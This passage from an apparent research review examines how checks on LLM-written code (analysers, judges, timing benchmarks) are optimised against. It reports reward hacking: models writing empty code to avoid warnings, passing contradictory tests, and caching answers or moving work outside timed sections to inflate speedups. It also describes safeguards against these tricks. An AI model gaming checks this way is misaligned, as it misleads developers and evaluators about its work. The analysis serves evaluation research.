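| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.19 | 7.41 | 18.0 | 35.9 |
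| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.76 | 9.17 | 21.1 | 31.3 |

All seven models wrote longer and more complex code. The reference solutions averaged a complexity of 4.62. No model's correctness changed significantly. An earlier version of the study found that the prompt made Gemini less accurate, but this was because a limit on output length cut off some of its longer programs. When Siddeeq and colleagues raised the limit, Gemini's score under the security prompt rose from 83.8% to 91.4%, the same as under the standard prompt.

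The more complex code may not be worse. The price function from the section on invalid input has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 when it only multiplies the price by the quantity. Four separate checks, two that the arguments are whole numbers and two that they are not negative, raise this to 5. The function is still as easy to follow as the flat version of `can_borrow`, but cyclomatic complexity does not reflect this because it ignores nesting.

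However, each check adds a path that someone has to test, and the check itself can contain a mistake, such as rejecting a valid input. If every caller already validates the data, the checks are unnecessary, and developers in Luo and colleagues' study disliked unnecessary precautions.

The value of the extra code therefore depends on what it prevents, which CodeAssay did not measure. It has no tests written to find security holes. The two static analysis tools it used found few problems under either prompt, and asking for security did not consistently reduce the number. The reference solutions are not a fair standard either, because they answer the shorter request.

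In Han and colleagues' experiment, robustness fell and maintainability rose when the prompt mentioned only speed, which leaves the same question open. A benchmark could answer it by comparing the model's program with a reference solution that also validates its inputs. Tests with invalid input would show whether the model's checks work. A second model could then make the same change to versions with and without the checks, as in MaintainBench, to see whether the checks make the code harder to modify.

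## What happens when models are optimised against the checks

Developers can use a check to change code as well as to grade it. They can ask for a property in the prompt, generate several programs and keep the one that scores best, return a tool's report to the model, or reward good scores during training. These methods often improve the score much more than they improve the code.

### Why a good measurement can be a poor target

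Most checks measure a sign of quality, because measuring the quality itself would take too long. Here is an invented function with a fault:

```python
def total_price(price, quantity, discount):
    return price * quantity
```

Pylint warns that the function never uses `discount`. In ordinary code this warning is useful because it often means that the programmer forgot something. But a model told to remove the warning can apply the discount, delete the argument, or add a line that mentions `discount` and does nothing with it. All three remove the warning, but only applying the discount fixes the function. The absence of warnings is therefore weaker evidence of good code once the model is trying to remove them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

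Selection can also inflate a score even when the model does nothing to game the check. Suppose a model writes sixteen programs that all take exactly 1 second, and timings on a noisy machine have a standard deviation of 12%. The fastest of the sixteen timings will be about 0.79 seconds on average. Someone who keeps that program will see an improvement of about 21% that disappears when they time it again.

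### From a request to a reward

Asking for a property in the prompt applies the least optimisation pressure, because the model gets no feedback on its score. Sun and colleagues had three models patch real software issues and found that prompting for better quality gave unstable results.

Best-of-n sampling applies more optimisation pressure. The model writes n programs, and a ranking rule picks one, for example the program with the fewest warnings among those that pass the tests. Best-of-n is a fairer baseline than a single attempt for methods that call a model several times, because it also runs the model more than once.

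A feedback loop returns the output of an analyser or profiler to the model, which revises the code and tries again. The results depend on what that output contains. Kadam cites EffiLearner, in which giving CodeLlama-70B a line-by-line profile cut the running time of its code by 9.6%, but giving it only the total time and memory use made its code 51.9% slower.

Training is the strongest form of optimisation against the checks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, an automatic rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Any habit that raises the score then carries over to later tasks. Chambon and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that small problems with timing noise can make training fail when speed is the reward. After they calibrated the timing and adapted the training method, the share of a small model's programs that passed a test of both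 correctness and speed rose from 18.0% to 31.3%.

### Ten techniques with the same number of calls

Kadam's October 2026 review includes a controlled comparison of ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, two versions of Google's Gemma 4, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each technique had the same budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, and calls to a reviewer counted towards it. Techniques that need only one call used the rest of the budget for best-of-n sampling.

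The best-of-n ranking rule discarded programs that failed the example tests in the prompt, then chose the one with the lowest importance-weighted count of findings from Pylint and two security tools. The analyser loop used the same three tools, returned up to three findings per round, and kept a revision only if the example tests still passed and the number of findings fell.

This table shows results for two of the models with four calls per task. The issues are SonarQube's maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, the judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which scores from 1 to 5, and the speed score is EvalPerf's normalised score.

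| Technique | Opus 5.5: issues | Judge | Speed | Gemma 4 31B: issues | Judge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 21.37 | 4.30 | 78.06 | 26.52 | 3.74 | 78.11 |
| Quality instruction | 20.01 | 4.42 | 79.90 | 24.73 | 4.03 | 68.91 |
| Plan before coding | 18.71 | 4.59 | 79.20 | 23.56 | 4.03 | 78.52 |
| Self-critique | 20.45 | 4.31 | 75.28 | 24.59 | 4.21 | 75.52 |
| Separate reviewer | 17.80 | 4.47 | 78.86 | 23.08 | 4.16 | 78.02 |
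| Retrieved style guides and examples | 17.32 | 4.52 | 76.24 | 20.10 | 4.16 | 75.72 |
| Best of four | 15.32 | 4.73 | 76.96 | 19.23 | 4.48 | 80.84 |
| Analyser loop | 7.81 | 4.53 | 75.46 | 10.19 | 3.94 | 80.44 |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | – | – | – | 16.73 | 4.54 | 81.59 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse code | – | – | – | 15.08 | 4.51 | 81.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | – | 12.93 | 4.51 | 78.86 |

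Plain best-of-four selection left fewer issues than the five prompting, critique, review and retrieval techniques. The quality instruction seems to have increased the number of issues. With best-of-four selection in both cases, Opus 5.5's programs had 20.01 issues with the instruction and 15.32 without it.

With a single call, the instruction added 4 to 7 issues per 1,000 lines for all four models and made their programs 9% to 14% longer. However, the tasks came from RACE and NoFunEval, whose prompts already state a quality requirement, so the experiment tests the effect of a second request, which could be smaller than that of a first.

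The analyser loop roughly halved the number of issues compared with best-of-four, but it did not bring a similar gain on measures outside the analysers. Average cognitive complexity changed by at most 0.61, rising on some models and falling on others, and the judge rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-four's on all four models.

This does not establish that the loop makes code worse. The judge rated the loop's code above the single attempt's on three of the four models, and human raters placed it 0.14 points below best-of-four, within the 0.26 margin of error. There is much stronger evidence that removing half the warnings did not make the code noticeably easier to read.

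Reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed the tests and had no findings, showed the same pattern. It led to about a third fewer issues than best-of-four on both Gemma models, while the judge's scores hardly changed.

The quality instruction lowered Gemma 4 31B's speed score by 9.2 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 4.4, both more than the margin of error. Six techniques seemed to beat best-of-four on benchmarks that use elapsed time, scoring higher in 22 of 24 comparisons on Mercury and 21 of 24 on EffiBench-X. On EvalPerf, which uses instruction counts, they scored higher in only 5 of 24.

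The loop's test gate did not fully preserve correctness either. DeepSWE is a set of 113 repository tasks written in 2026, so contamination is unlikely. Opus 5.5 solved 75.17% of them in a single run and 66.24% with the analyser loop. No other model had a significant drop.

### Sixty-six techniques against one baseline

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, choosing up to ten from each family by combining the most cited with recent ones that reported the largest gains. Kadam could check a published number for 52 of the techniques and reproduced it within 5% for 48 of them.

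By point estimates, 51 of the 66 techniques improved every measure of their target compared with a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n sampling, with an average of about four calls, only CodeChain was better on its main measure by more than the 95% margin of error. Another 22 techniques were worse by more than that margin, and the differences for the other 43 were within it. In CodeChain, the model writes code in small modules and reuses the best ones in later revisions. About 2.5% of 66 comparisons, or one or two, should come out ahead by chance, so this one result is weak evidence for CodeChain.

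The best-of-n baseline had an advantage on maintainability because it chose programs partly by their Pylint findings, and the Pylint score was the main measure for the maintainability techniques. The baseline was therefore also optimising against the check. It had no such advantage on speed, because its ranking rule did not include running time. Yet no speed technique significantly beat it on EvalPerf, and only 9 of the 22 scored higher than a single attempt.

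Some techniques used fewer calls than the baseline, which also put them at a disadvantage in the comparison. But when Kadam matched each family with a best-of-n run that made about as many calls, the number of families that improved every measure of their target rose only from 16 to 19.

### Thirteen current models

Kadam scored single attempts by thirteen models and compared the results with their pass rates on recent programming contests, which ranged from 21.94% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.82% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models with higher pass rates had fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96) and higher scores from the judge (0.90). Pass rate correlated only weakly with speed, at 0.22 on EvalPerf and 0.15 on Mercury. Despite having the lowest pass rate, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.41 on EvalPerf, slightly above Opus 5.5.

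Three of the thirteen models were far weaker than the rest, and a separate group like this can produce a high correlation by itself. The results therefore provide less evidence about differences among the leading models.

More capable models did better when the task was to make an existing project faster. Across the models, pass rates on DeepSWE had a correlation of 0.95 with GSO scores and 0.98 with SWE-fficiency scores. More capable models may therefore be better at optimising code on request but no better at writing fast short functions by default.

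These experiments have important limits. Kadam, the only author, rated some of the outputs, and the other human raters work at the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models under test. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the analyser loop below best-of-four on three of the four models and above it on none, which makes bias in one judge a less likely explanation for the loop's lower ratings.

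The same number of calls can also use very different amounts of text. The maintainability scores include incorrect programs, so a technique that breaks code could look better than it is. Most of the tasks were short Python functions, and the 66-way comparison used only one model.

### Code that scores well without being good

The simplest way to avoid warnings is to write less code. Kadam cites a study in which effectively empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index and no code smells. The index's formula almost guarantees a high score for such output. A function body containing only `return None` has one line, a complexity of 1 and a Halstead volume of 2, so its index is 100 × (171 − 5.2 × ln 2 − 0.23) / 171, or 97.8.

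Training a model to avoid warnings can teach it to write no useful code. If the reward is minus the number of warnings, a useful program with three warnings scores −3 and an empty file scores 0. The REAL project trained models with feedback from program analysis, and when it rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty code or only comments. The PurpCode project, which trained models to write secure code, found that a model can learn that writing no code always counts as secure.

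Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In a user study of CORE, a system that revises code until it satisfies an analyser, reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed the analyser's checks.

Models can also game correctness tests. ImpossibleBench gives models tests that contradict the task description, so a program can pass only by violating the description. GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Speed and maintainability checks that rely on tests to confirm correctness have the same weakness.

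### Cached answers and other timing shortcuts

If a benchmark times a program several times on the same input, the program can appear faster than it is by reusing its first answer. Suppose the calculation takes 1 second and the benchmark runs it 30 times. A program that stores its first answer and returns it 29 more times takes about 1 second in total instead of 30, so it appears to be 30 times faster, but it is no faster when run once on new data.

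In several 2026 benchmarks, agents made their code look faster by exploiting how it was timed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which tests code for graphics processors, describes agents that computed a result during the correctness check and reused it during timing, and others that moved work outside the timed section. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a program by Qwen3.8-27B ran 5,309 times as fast as the original code when the benchmark's designers deliberately kept the inputs fixed, but 20 times as fast on new inputs. The model had found a real improvement, but the cached result made the speedup look about 265 times larger.

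It is not always clear what counts as cheating. *PerfAgent* (2026) includes a manual review of 18 patches that an LLM-based detector had flagged on a smaller version of SWE-fficiency. Several stored the results of repeated calls. One patch to the plotting library Matplotlib postponed a matrix calculation until another part of the program needed the result. The timed script never used it, so the calculation never ran.

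Programmers often store results or postpone work because doing so can help real users. Similarly, *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) notes that tuning code for one fixed workload is sensible if the code will run that workload in practice. It suggests replacing the benchmark's data with equivalent data and checking whether the same idea still helps. The Matplotlib patch might pass this test if the new script also ignored the matrix, so the replacement should change how the code is used as well as the numbers.

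### Safeguards

A correctness gate gives no credit to code that fails its tests, so a model gains nothing by writing an empty program. Kadam found that the reinforcement learning methods that avoided this collapse paired their quality reward with a correctness reward. Blyth and colleagues used an analyser loop that kept a revision only if it did not fail the tests or worsen the overall score. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the pass rate rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

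A gate can catch only the errors its tests check for. If every visible test of `total_price` uses a discount of 0, a version that ignores the discount will pass. Opus 5.5's drop on DeepSWE happened even though the loop ran the visible tests.

A held-out instrument measures the same property with a tool that played no part in the optimisation. Kadam used this approach to find that the analyser loop's gains did not extend to complexity or the judge's scores. Held-out measurement also showed a gap in security. Of 29 security techniques, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that passed both functional and security tests. The second instrument must be independent in practice, so SonarQube would be a poor choice here, because in Kadam's experiments it also imported the reports of the tools that drove the loop.

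Hidden inputs protect against stored answers and overfitting. *HPCAgent-Bench* changes the inputs between timed runs and uses a secret set for the final grade. The scoring tool that agents can call uses a different set and returns only the speedup, so agents cannot use it to look up results. The drop from 5,309 to 20 is direct evidence that changing the inputs works.

*SpecBench* (2026) counts an optimisation as gaming if the program gets faster on the public task but fails or gets no faster on the hidden one. It also reports the gap between the two improvements, each as a share of the original performance. If a patch cuts the public task from 100 seconds to 50 and the hidden task from 200 to 190, the improvements are 50% and 5%, so the gap is 45 percentage points. The patch does not count as gaming because the hidden task still got slightly faster, but the gap shows partial overfitting that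 the yes-or-no rule misses. However, the hidden tasks are more complex by design, so some of the gap may exist only because they are harder to speed up.

Speed benchmarks can also reject timings that the hardware could not achieve. If a program has to read 8 gigabytes from memory that supplies 100 gigabytes per second, it needs at least 0.08 seconds. A reading of 0.001 seconds means that the program skipped the work or the timer missed it. *HPCAgent-Bench* uses such limits. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code for specialised AI processors, requires a complete output before it accepts a timing. The principles behind its defences are public, but exactly what triggers them is not, which makes the defences harder to evade and harder for outsiders to check.

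Human review can catch what the automatic checks miss, as the CORE and PerfAgent reviews did, but it is expensive. A random sample is enough to find common problems. If 5% of programs game a check, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%, so reviewers should also read the programs with the most surprising scores.
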